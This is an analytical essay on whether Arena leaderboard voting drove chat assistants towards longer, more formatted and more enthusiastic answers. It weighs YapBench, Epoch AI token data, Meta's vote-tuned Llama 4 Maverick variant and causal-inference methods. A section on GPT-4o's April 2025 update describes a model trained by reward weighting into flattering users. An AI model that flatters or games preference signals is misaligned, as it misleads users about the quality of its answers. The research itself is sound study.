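Borisov and colleagues identified most models by undated names such as "gpt-4o", which may refer to a later snapshot than the original release. The gpt-4o in the table could therefore date from before or after Arena introduced style control in August 2024, so the table can't show whether the trend changed then.

A table of Arena-Hard results from July 2024 uses dated snapshots, which avoids this problem. Timmli, in *Arena-Hard-Auto Leaderboard UI*, added it to Arena's leaderboard files. It gives the average number of tokens in each model's answers to the same difficult prompts:

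| Date in snapshot name | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 334 | 423 |
| June 2023 | 401 | 354 |
| November 2023 | 285 | |
| January 2024 | 329 | 619 (GPT-4 Turbo preview) |
| April 2024 | | 662 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| May 2024 | | 696 (GPT-4o) |

These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's leading models became wordier. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote 65% more than the original GPT-4 on the same prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, shows no such trend, so the change was not company-wide. Its wordiest snapshot still wrote 41% more than its tersest, so a model name without a date can cover versions that write answers of very different lengths.

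Both tests find a large increase between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Their results differ for GPT-4o, which has less excess text than GPT-4 Turbo on YapBench but writes slightly longer answers on Arena-Hard. The difference may come from the model snapshots or the prompts. A more capable model may have more to write on difficult questions, but it has little reason to write more on a simple factual question, such as the capital of Australia. Using fixed prompts removes changes in the prompt mix, but the result then depends on which prompts the researchers chose.

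YapBench also tests models without a system prompt, but companies usually give their chat products one and can use it to ask for shorter or friendlier answers. A change to ChatGPT's system prompt could therefore alter the style users see without affecting its YapBench score.

YapBench's scores leave out Markdown characters. The words in a heading count, but the symbols that format it do not, and putting a word in bold doesn't change the score. The benchmark therefore measures only length. It could miss a large increase in formatting, and it counts an enthusiastic opening such as "Great question!" only as extra characters.

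The margins in the table reflect uncertainty about which prompts the test includes, but not the choice of snapshot, the lack of a system prompt or the researchers' judgement of what counts as sufficient. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts for which a detailed answer is helpful. Without them, YapBench can't distinguish an assistant that has learned when to be brief from one that is always brief.

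### The trend across 57 models

Borisov and colleagues also compared scores with release dates for the 57 models whose dates they had. The correlation was $r = 0.21$, which they interpreted as a sign that unnecessary text tends to increase over time. But release date explains only $r^2 \approx 0.04$, or 4%, of the variance in scores. To test whether the correlation could be due to chance, one can calculate

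$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.21\sqrt{\frac{55}{0.956}} \approx 1.59$$

With 55 degrees of freedom, this gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12, meaning that if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about one sample in eight. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so the data are compatible with both no trend and a moderate one.

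Even this calculation treats the models as independent, but many belong to the same family and share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than 57 independent models would. The correlation also combines changes in each developer's models with changes in which developers and model sizes are in the sample. If newer entries include more small open models, and those tend to be wordier, scores will rise with release date even if no developer changed its style.

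A larger problem is that the sample begins too late. Borisov and colleagues ran the test around the end of 2025, when many older models were no longer available. The only models from before 2024 appear to be GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Two of these are among the three tersest models in the test, so they could explain much of the upward slope. YapBench has no models from the first year of the supposed drift to compare with later ones, except OpenAI's.

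## Capability gains and pairs of models that hold capability fixed

OpenAI's leading models wrote much longer answers in 2024 than in early 2023, but they had also become much more capable. A more capable model has more information to include, usually shows the steps when it can solve a problem that way, and can keep a long text coherent enough to write a full plan where an older model would have managed an outline. Capability gains could therefore have lengthened answers even without preference votes. They explain emoji and enthusiasm less well, because adding those to an answer takes no extra ability.

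### Answer length on questions with a right answer

The research group Epoch AI records models' scores and average token use on benchmark questions, where nobody votes on the answers. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that average length grew about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Reasoning models now use about eight times as many tokens as ordinary models.

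A reasoning model's answer length has to be measured separately from its reasoning length, because its total token count includes working that the user may never see. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* gives an example in which a DeepSeek model is asked which continent Brazil is on. The model's reasoning includes a double-check of the fact, speculation about whether the question is for a school assignment and the possibility of mentioning the hemisphere. The token count is therefore high, even though the final answer is only two words long.

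Among ordinary models, response length and skill rose together. The table shows scores and average tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Developer | Early model | Spring 2024 or shortly before | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, June 2023: 31%, 216 tokens | GPT-4 Turbo: 47%, 565 | GPT-4.1: 67%, 797 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 35%, 200 | Claude 3 Opus: 47%, 432 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 66%, 591 |
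| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 34%, 211 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 46%, 357 | Gemini 2.0 Pro: 66%, 625 |

The three developers moved almost in step, as they would if skill drove length. But they would also have moved together if all three had tuned on preferences, since a model that learns to be thorough in conversation may carry the habit into an exam. And skill clearly doesn't fix length. The three models in the middle column score within a point of each other, yet GPT-4 Turbo used 58% more tokens than Gemini 1.5 Pro. (Developers split text into tokens differently, which may explain part of that gap.)

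### Comparing models with equal scores

The obvious adjustment is to compare older and newer models with similar scores. Epoch AI's table has 78 GPQA Diamond entries for ordinary models, some of them successive snapshots of the same model. Splitting them at the end of June 2024 gives these median lengths in tokens:

| GPQA score | Released by June 2024 | Released later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
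| Below 30% | 379 (11 entries) | 507 (3) | +34% |
| 30–40% | 356 (15) | 431 (4) | +21% |
| 41–49% | 500 (10) | 618 (16) | +24% |
| All scores | 379 (37) | 617 (41) | +63% |

The last row includes models that scored 50% or more, only one of which came out in the earlier period. Later models wrote 63% more overall, but only 21 to 34% more than earlier models with similar scores, or about 25% on average. Holding skill, as measured by GPQA, roughly constant therefore removes more than half of the growth. The comparison is crude because two of the bands contain very few later models and the mix of developers changed.

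Adjusting for a capability score also has a deeper problem, because writing more can itself raise the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66% with 591 tokens in its ordinary mode and 77% with 13,013 tokens when it reasoned first. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* says that such models do better partly because they think for longer. If a developer lengthens its model's working to please voters and the score rises as a result, adjusting for the score removes some of the effect the analyst is looking for.

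Suppose, using invented numbers, that models from developers who ignore leaderboard rank write ten tokens per answer for every point they score on a capability test. One developer's model would have scored 50 and written 500-token answers if the developer had ignored rank. Instead, the developer pursues rank and adds 100 tokens of working to each answer, which raises the model's score to 54 and its answers to 600 tokens. An analyst who holds capability fixed will compare it with a model from a rank-ignoring developer that also scores 54 and writes 540-token answers. The analyst will estimate that pursuing rank added 60 tokens, when it added 100.

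The adjustment can also err in the other direction and count useful text as padding, because no test covers every skill. Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 26% on GPQA Diamond, about what guessing would score, while average length rose from 379 tokens to 1,043. But on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the score rose from 6% to 23%, so some of the added text may have been useful working.

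Scores based on a judge's preferences are even worse measures of skill. DatologyAI cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that rewarding a chat model for length alone reproduced most of the apparent benefit of preference tuning. An analyst who adjusts for such scores is therefore partly adjusting for length. LMSYS's style control removes some of the effect of length from Arena's scores. LMSYS treated length as a confounder because it wanted to measure how good each model was, but length is the outcome in a study of why answers grew longer.

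Borisov and colleagues avoid much of this by using prompts where a more capable model has no reason to write more. Other evidence suggests that capable models can be brief. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 79% of basic maths questions correctly using about 380 tokens per question, while Phi-4-reasoning answered 72% correctly using about 6,070. Yet limiting Phi-4-reasoning to 1,024 tokens cut its accuracy to 53%, so a model can come to depend on long working without being more accurate than one that writes less.

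Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Feedback Forensics*, 2025) tested recent assistants on English prompts from Arena, using a language model to compare each answer with GPT-4o's. GPT-5.3-Chat was generally more concise than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wordier. All three came out well over a year after GPT-4o. More capable models can write longer answers, but developers still seem to have a good deal of choice about whether their assistants do.

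### Two versions of one model

A better design is to compare two models that share a base and differ only in how the developer tuned them. Most of a model's knowledge comes from the base, so they should be much closer in capability than models from different generations.

Snapshots of GPT-4o come close to this. OpenAI says that each of its major ChatGPT updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training, the stage that includes preference tuning. Between the May and November 2024 snapshots, Epoch AI's figures show the following:

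| Test | Score, May and November | Tokens, May and November | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49%, 48% | 588, 726 | +23% |
| MATH, hardest level | 51%, 50% | 671, 791 | +18% |
| Mock AIME (a maths competition) | 6%, 6% | 736, 991 | +35% |

The answers became longer on all three tests but the scores did not improve on any, so greater skill is unlikely to explain the added length. By contrast, between the June and October 2024 snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores rose by one to five points, while GPQA answers became 16% shorter and answers on the other two tests became slightly longer.

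Comparing two models of equal capability separates style from skill, but it doesn't show what the developer was tuning for. Showing that requires two versions made for different purposes, and at least one well-known pair meets this condition.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 for anyone to download. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. Testers soon noticed that the model they had downloaded behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard.

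Arena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it was changing its policies to prevent such confusion. It added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

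Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of variants and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. heise online adds that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. His denial does not address whether Meta tuned the model to please voters, which would not require training on test questions.

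Findeis and colleagues used the published battles to measure how the two versions differed. They gave the released model the prompts that the experimental version had answered on Arena, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They report a "strength" for each trait, which multiplies two quantities:

$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

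Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge saw a difference, and $p$ is the share of those in which the experimental version showed more of the trait. Strength is therefore the share of all pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which it showed less. A strength of 0.97 for verbosity means the experimental version was wordier on at least 97% of prompts.

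Findeis and colleagues used the same measure to see which traits people prefer. Here they calculated strength by comparing how often the preferred answer showed more of the trait with how often it showed less. They analysed Arena votes from mid-2024 and MultiPref, a separate dataset of choices by expert and non-expert annotators.

| Trait | Experimental version against released version | Arena voters' preference | MultiPref annotators' preference |
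|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Engages more with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| More formal | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 | −0.29 |

People's preferences were mild but the models differed almost completely, as the amplification described by Shapira and colleagues would produce. But Arena's voters had barely any preference for enthusiasm, engagement or personal pronouns, and the experimental version was full of all three. The MultiPref annotators liked these traits more. Perhaps Meta tuned on annotators' choices rather than Arena votes, or the traits came with longer answers. Meta may also have aimed for what it thought voters liked. Neither Meta's statement nor Arena's explains how Meta customised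 the model.

Strength measures how consistently two models differ, not how much, so a model that always wrote one extra sentence could also score 0.97. The judge was a language model, though Findeis and colleagues found strong agreement when two of them labelled a sample by hand.

With style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. If length and Markdown had been its only advantages over the released version, and style control had fully removed them, it should have fallen to around 32nd. Style control may have adjusted too little, because at the time it ignored tone and emoji, and it is unreliable for a model whose answers are almost always long. Or voters may have found the experimental version's answers better in substance. The Decoder also cautions that neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally, so a large fall in rank may correspond to a modest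 fall in score.

The pair is strong evidence that a developer can give a model this style by optimising it for human preference. Both versions were Llama 4 Maverick, so greater capability is a weak explanation for the wordier style. Equal capability is still an assumption, because outsiders can no longer run the experimental version on GPQA or any other test.

The released version was also tuned on preferences. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta trained the released models with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. If preference tuning had already made the released version wordier, the comparison would miss that part of the effect. The two versions also had different uses. Meta called the experimental one "chat-optimized", and Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, described it as tuned for conversationality.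 A company might want a chattier model for its own app even if no leaderboard existed. The experimental version's style may also come partly from selection among the 27 private variants tested before the launch, as well as from training.

The released version is the one that matters for style drift, and comparing the pair does little to explain why that version writes as it does. If anything, Meta seems to have thought that developers wanted to download something different from what suited Arena. The Decoder considers it likely that other companies optimise for the leaderboard in similar ways, but nobody has published a comparable pair from another developer.

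### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Later that month, OpenAI changed the tone of GPT-4o through a process that, by its own account, did not involve Arena. The sycophantic update began reaching ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, which softened much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

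This reversal is a useful comparison because it was so fast. The tone changed when the update arrived and changed back when OpenAI withdrew it, all within a week. Capability and users' habits can hardly have changed and changed back that quickly.

OpenAI's account also explains how such a change can happen. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, for example on correctness, safety and whether users like it. The developer chooses how much each signal counts. With just two signals, the total reward is

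$$r = w_{\text{main}}\, r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{user}}\, r_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a plain one, while the signal from user ratings scores it 0.5 above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 higher, so training encourages flattery. Only the weights differ, so a model can be trained towards flattery even if users like it no more than before.

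OpenAI believes something like this happened when it added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no test with only the new signal removed, so the ratings' share of the effect is unknown.

The tests before the launch are at least as relevant to the case against Arena. OpenAI gives a promising candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their usage and their preferences in side-by-side comparisons. These comparisons are much like Arena battles, but they take place inside OpenAI's own product. In April, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from these tests than to the expert testers' doubts.

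A developer can therefore select a model by popular vote without a public leaderboard. If Arena had never opened, OpenAI could still have asked its hundreds of millions of users which answers they preferred. This weakens the premise that nothing else would have replaced Arena's influence, at least for tone and for companies with a large chat product. Smaller developers lack that supply of ratings, so Arena may have mattered more to them. Arena may also have influenced OpenAI indirectly, as Surge AI alleges.

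The episode is weaker evidence about length and formatting, because OpenAI's accounts of it don't mention longer answers or more bullet points. It suggests that user ratings can change an assistant's tone, but the version was in use for only a few days, so it doesn't explain two years of drift.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No comparison can adjust for every confounder. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to produce the observed result by itself. If it would have to be implausibly strong, the causal explanation remains credible.

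In the invented figures used earlier for the probability of necessity, 80% of rank-seekers' models grew much wordier, against 60% of other developers' models. A large budget for annotators could account for this whole difference even if pursuing rank had no effect. This would happen if every rank-seeker had such a budget, only half of the other developers did, and models grew much wordier 80% of the time when their developer had the budget and 40% of the time when it didn't. The rank-seekers' figure would then be 80%, and the others' would be the average of 80% and 40%, which is 60%.

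This confounder is twice as common among rank-seekers and doubles the chance of growing wordier. In general, if a confounder multiplies the chance of the outcome by at most $a$ and is at most $b$ times as common in the exposed group, the largest ratio it can create between the groups is

$$\frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

With $a = b = 2$, this gives $4/3$, which is the ratio of 80% to 60%. A confounder that is weaker in both respects could explain only part of the gap. A budget could plausibly double the chance, so a gap of this size between developers would be fairly weak evidence against Arena.

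Later models in Epoch AI's table wrote 1.63 times as much as earlier ones overall, and about 1.25 times as much as earlier models with similar GPQA scores. The skill that GPQA measures therefore accounts for an increase of about 30% (1.63 / 1.25 ≈ 1.30). For capability to explain the remaining 25% too, some other skill would have to lengthen answers by almost as much, independently of the GPQA score.

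A hidden gain in skill could quite possibly explain the longer answers in the table as a whole. The mathematical ability that Llama 3.1 8B gained would be one candidate. This explanation is harder to believe for GPT-4o, whose answers grew by 18 to 35% while its science and mathematics scores stayed flat. The skill would have to lengthen its answers to exam questions without helping it answer more of them correctly.

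It is very hard to believe that a hidden difference in skill made the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick wordier and more enthusiastic on nearly every prompt. A special system prompt could have done so, but that would be another way of customising the model for voters. A more serious limit is that Findeis and colleagues had only one pair of models from one company, and testing more prompts could not show how another developer would have behaved.

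## Timing before and after style-controlled rankings

In August 2024, Arena introduced a ranking that adjusted for the usual advantage of long, formatted answers. If developers had been lengthening answers to climb the leaderboard, they now had less reason to continue. No published study appears to have tested whether they stopped. OpenAI's scores on fixed prompts allow a rough test, but the result depends on which snapshot of GPT-4o Borisov and colleagues used.

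### Projecting the old trend

A before-and-after design, also called an interrupted time series, compares what happened after an event with a projection of the earlier trend. A common version is

$$S_t = a + bt + cD_t + d\,(t - T)\,D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $S_t$ is a measure of the style of assistants released in month $t$, such as their average answer length. $T$ is the month when the effect should begin to show, and $D_t$ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The counterfactual is $a + bt$, the earlier trend continued. The coefficient $c$ measures a sudden jump, and $d$ measures a change in slope.

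Suppose the average answer grows by 10 tokens a month until it reaches 420 tokens, and then by 2 a month. Six months after the slowdown, it is 432 tokens long, but the old trend would have taken it to 480. The estimated effect is −48 tokens, even though answers kept getting longer.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued. This is doubtful for answer length, because there is a limit to how much readers will read and how much developers can spend on generating text. If growth in length was about to slow anyway, the analyst will mistake the slowdown for an effect of style control.

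### From optional view to default

LMSYS launched style control on 28 August 2024 as an extra view beside the ordinary ranking, which remained the headline ranking for months. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a technical report on a Tencent model, reproduces the leaderboard of 18 May 2025, sorted by unadjusted rank with the style-controlled rank in the second column. An automated copy from 12 June, in Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), has the same layout and lists an xAI model as tied for third unadjusted but eighth with style control.

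It is unclear when style control became the default for the text ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entry for the switch, but the log starts on 14 July 2025. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has logged every change to its methods since that month. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its search leaderboard, which ranks assistants that look things up on the web, would default to the standard Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This suggests that the text ranking already used style control by default.

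The switch therefore probably happened between mid-May and mid-July 2025, perhaps when the site relaunched in late May. The June copy doesn't rule out that date, because LMArena kept the old site online and Cherry Studio may have copied from it. By October 2026, LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, labelled the style-controlled text ranking the "default view". Zilinskas and colleagues note that Compar:IA also turns style control on by default.

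### How much the reward fell

An optional view reduces the reward for length only as far as developers care about it. Suppose a developer lengthens its model's answers by one standard deviation, which raises the log-odds of winning by $g$. Style control subtracts the usual benefit of that much length, which LMSYS put at 0.249. If the developer gives the adjusted ranking a weight of $w$ and the unadjusted one a weight of $1 - w$, its gain is roughly

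$$g - 0.249\,w$$

Suppose the extra text is mostly padding and persuades voters less than extra length usually does, so that $g = 0.15$. A developer that looks only at the unadjusted ranking gains 26 rating points. The gain falls to 17 points with $w = 0.2$ and becomes a loss of 17 with $w = 1$, because style control subtracts more points than the padding adds. Padding may therefore have benefited developers when style control was an optional view in 2024, but it could have hurt them once style control became the default in 2025.

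Style control changed how Arena scored votes but not how people voted. LMArena found that voters' taste for style was fairly stable over time, so a developer that trained on the votes would have kept learning that people liked longer answers. Comparing models from before and after the change can therefore test whether developers changed their models' style to gain rank, but it can't rule out an effect through training data.

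### Features that style control left alone

If leaderboard rank drove style, answer length and Markdown use should have levelled off or fallen once developers had time to respond to style-controlled rankings. A developer can switch to a different release candidate within weeks, but changes to training take longer. OpenAI released snapshots of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, so about three months seems a reasonable minimum to allow for a response.

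Tone should have behaved differently, because Arena did not adjust for it until Chen and colleagues introduced sentiment control in April 2025. For about eight months, developers could still gain rank from enthusiasm while the adjusted ranking no longer rewarded length in the same way. This makes tone a comparison group within the same models. With length $L$ and enthusiasm $E$ both in standard deviations, the contrast is

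$$(\Delta L_{\text{after}} - \Delta L_{\text{before}}) - (\Delta E_{\text{after}} - \Delta E_{\text{before}})$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change per month. Suppose growth in length slows from 0.10 to 0.02 and growth in enthusiasm from 0.08 to 0.06. The contrast is −0.08 + 0.02 = −0.06. The analyst treats the slowdown that both features share as the work of some common cause, and attributes only the rest to style control.

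Several explanations that predict similar trends in length differ in what they predict for tone:

| Main cause of style | Length and Markdown after August 2024 | Enthusiasm after August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of adjusted rank | Level off or fall | Keeps rising |
| Training on raw votes | Keep rising | Keeps rising |
| Users' complaints about padding and gush | Fall | Falls |
| Capability gains | Keep rising on hard questions | Little change |

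Tone is an imperfect comparison. The coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the one for length, so developers had little to gain from enthusiasm. A developer that could no longer gain from length might also have worked harder on tone, which would make the contrast with length too large. But shorter answers leave less room for compliments, so cutting length could also reduce enthusiasm and make the contrast too small.

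No published series seems to measure enthusiasm on the same prompts before and after August 2024, so nobody can calculate the change yet. The limited evidence on tone is mixed. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for sentiment as well as style, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose. The two that dropped came out in 2025, which fits the rank explanation, but so did Claude 3.7, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

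Emoji did almost nothing to win over the average voter, so a developer chasing rank could have removed them without losing it. OpenAI's promise of fewer emoji in March 2025, which Willison quotes, therefore seems to be only weak evidence against the prediction, even though Arena did not yet adjust for emoji.

### The test on OpenAI's models

On YapBench, the test by Borisov and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 51.2 excess characters, GPT-4 Turbo 252.5, GPT-4o 167.2 and GPT-4.1 168.0. Scores peaked with GPT-4 Turbo, whose final version dates from April 2024, and had already fallen by GPT-4o.

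GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, more than three months before style control. If Borisov and colleagues tested that snapshot, style control can't have caused the fall of 85 characters from GPT-4 Turbo. The same is true of the August snapshot, whose name is dated 6 August and which LMSYS included in the first style-controlled ranking. If they tested the November snapshot, the whole fall came after style control, though OpenAI would have had less than three months to respond.

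GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, late enough that a change in training could have affected it. The table compares its score with two projections. The first extends a straight line through the scores of GPT-4 (dated to March 2023), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o (if it came before style control). The second assumes excess length stayed at its last level before style control.

| Snapshot of GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 if the line had continued | Shortfall | GPT-4.1 if the last level had held | Shortfall |
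|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 339 | 171 | 167 | None |
| August 2024 | 291 | 123 | 167 | None |
| November 2024 | 438 | 270 | 253 | 85 |

The straight line suggests that style control had a large effect whichever snapshot is correct, but it is hard to believe because it rests on two or three models and most of its slope comes from the jump between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The flat projection, which is more cautious, gives no effect for the first two snapshots and a fall of about a third for the last.

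Treating the published margins as independent gives a 95% margin of roughly ±26 characters for the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ±40 for the fall from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The fall is therefore probably real, but its date is unknown. GPT-4o's answers to Epoch AI's science and mathematics questions grew by 18 to 35% between May and November 2024, which suggests that the November snapshot was not a generally terser model. A model can become terser on simple requests and wordier on exam questions, but anyone who attributes the shorter answers to style control has to explain why the exam answers grew longer.

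OpenAI's main models are also a weak test of whether developers responded to style control. In the first style-controlled ranking, the May version of GPT-4o rose from 5th to 2nd and GPT-4 Turbo from 11th to 9th, while GPT-4o-mini fell. Style control may still have reduced what OpenAI could gain from longer answers, but its leading models had not lost any places to win back.

### Placebo dates

A useful check is to repeat the calculation with dates on which nothing happened to the ranking. If many of these placebo dates produce changes as large as the real one, the real one is weak evidence. OpenAI's main models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, give seven steps between successive releases:

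| Step | Change in excess characters |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | +28.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | +201.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | −85.3 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | −67.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | +11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | −25.0 |

If we use the May or August snapshot of GPT-4o, style control arrived during the step to GPT-4.1, which had the smallest of the seven changes. If we use the November snapshot, it arrived during the step from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, which had the largest fall. Even then, the largest of seven changes would occur at any given step by chance one time in seven, or about 14%.

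An analyst has to set the lag before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards makes it easy to find an effect. For example, an analyst could allow a longer lag and attribute the fall at GPT-5, almost a year later, to style control. To reach the usual 5% threshold with this method, the real date would have to stand out from at least 19 placebo dates, and OpenAI's main series has far too few dated releases for that.

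Arena has since released its full leaderboard history, with dated rankings both with and without style control. Researchers could use it to estimate how far each model would have fallen under style control on a given date, and to choose placebo dates when the ranking rules were stable. They would still need to measure the models' style on fixed prompts.

### Did developers act early?

The LMSYS post on style control cites earlier work on controlling for length in AlpacaEval, and critics were complaining about nicely formatted answers on Arena by April 2024. A developer might have expected Arena to adopt a similar adjustment and trained a terser model in advance. In that case, GPT-4o's lower score in May 2024 would reflect an early response.

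This is possible, but a developer that cut length in May would have ranked lower in the only ranking Arena published at the time. The May snapshot also wrote slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo on the difficult Arena-Hard prompts, so OpenAI had not cut length on all types of prompts. If falls in length before and after Arena introduced style control both count as responses to it, hardly any result could count against the theory. A researcher could leave out releases from the months just before and after the change and compare earlier models with later ones. If developers were responding to AlpacaEval, the effect would come from that leaderboard rather than Arena.

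### Was the change too weak to matter?

Few people looked at the style-controlled ranking, so developers had little reason to react to it. In April 2025, Meta was still advertising the unadjusted Arena score of its experimental Llama 4 Maverick. If other developers also ignored the style-controlled ranking, the absence of a break in answer-style trends in 2024 is weak evidence about how much they cared about rank.

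The switch to style control by default should be a better test, because it changed the headline number. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, too soon after the switch for much retraining. It scored 100.7, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged 99.3. There is no sign of a further fall, although models that already write so little on these prompts have less to cut. The relaunch brought a new interface at about the same time, so even a clear break in mid-2025 could have another cause.

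Models did not have to be brief to rank high with style control either. *Hunyuan-TurboS* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place on 18 May 2025, both with and without style control. On YapBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 539.8 excess characters, more than three times as many as GPT-4.1. Its first place with style control suggests that voters liked its answers for more than their length, and a developer in that position had little need to shorten them.

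The search leaderboard offers a test in the opposite direction. Arena launched it on 6 August 2025, so style control can have been its default for at most 20 days. After that, longer answers could raise a model's rank in search but not in the default chat ranking. If developers respond to rank, their search assistants should have grown wordier relative to their chat assistants. Search and chat answers also differ in purpose and sources, so a researcher would need to compare changes in length rather than the lengths alone.

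### Reasoning models arrived two weeks later

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models may show less of their working in the answer itself, so answers could get shorter for reasons unrelated to leaderboard rank. Borisov and colleagues exclude separately reported reasoning, so their scores would count this change as a reduction in padding.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 within days of each other in April 2025, under the same rankings. GPT-4.1 had 168.0 excess characters and o3 had only 84.3. GPT-5, which can also reason, was much closer to o3. The drop in excess characters from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore reflect OpenAI's move to reasoning models more than any response to Arena.

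Reasoning when answering doesn't seem to shorten the text. GPT-5.2 scored 89.8 with reasoning on and 86.8 with it off, and GPT-5.1 scored 120.8 with it on and 111.8 with it off. The shorter text more likely comes from how OpenAI trained these models. Leaving out reasoning models avoids the problem but leaves GPT-4.1 as the only main OpenAI model to represent the period after style control.

### Users could have asked for the same thing

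Readers tired of padding can complain directly to OpenAI, and business customers have a financial reason to because they usually pay per token. Borisov and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 Turbo's unnecessary text cost about $2.66 per 1,000 of their short prompts, the second-highest figure among the models they tested. OpenAI could have made GPT-4o terser for these customers, regardless of Arena.

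If length fell after August 2024 while enthusiasm kept rising, general user complaints would be a poor explanation for the shorter answers, since users who dislike padding often dislike gushing too. Complaints about cost would still fit, because a cheerful sentence costs no more than a dull one of the same length. To separate the effect of cost from that of leaderboard rank, a researcher could measure Markdown use in answers of equal length. Headings and bold type add few tokens, so a fall in their use would be hard to explain as an attempt to save money. YapBench ignores Markdown characters, so its published scores can't be used for this test.

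## Comparing developers with more and less exposure to the arena

Much else in the industry changed within months of Arena changing its rankings. Comparing developers can separate the leaderboard's effect from those other changes, provided they affected every developer equally. If the leaderboard caused the change in style, the assistants of developers with more exposure to it should have changed most. In the published evidence, this seems true of enthusiasm but not clearly of length or formatting.

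### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences, the standard method, subtracts the change in a less exposed group from the change in a more exposed group. The figures below are invented and show average words per answer to a fixed set of prompts.

| | Early models | Later models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed developers | 250 | 400 | +150 |
| Less exposed developers | 240 | 330 | +90 |
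| Difference | 10 | 70 | +60 |

The estimated effect of greater exposure is 60 words. This estimate excludes the 10-word gap that already existed between the groups and the 90 words that both groups gained, perhaps because models became more capable.

The estimate is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, so that the more exposed developers would also have added 90 words and reached 340. To see what happens if this assumption fails, split each group's change into the part that Arena caused, $a$, and the part that would have happened anyway, $g$. The method estimates

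$$(a_{\text{more}} - a_{\text{less}}) + (g_{\text{more}} - g_{\text{less}})$$

If the trends are parallel, the second bracket is zero. But suppose the more exposed developers sell chat apps to the public and would have added 130 words anyway to please their customers. The second bracket is then 40, and greater exposure added only 20 words.

Analysts usually check whether the groups they are comparing followed similar trends before the treatment began. That is nearly impossible in this case because the treatment, voting on Arena, began only five months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some of today's large developers, such as xAI, had no assistant by then.

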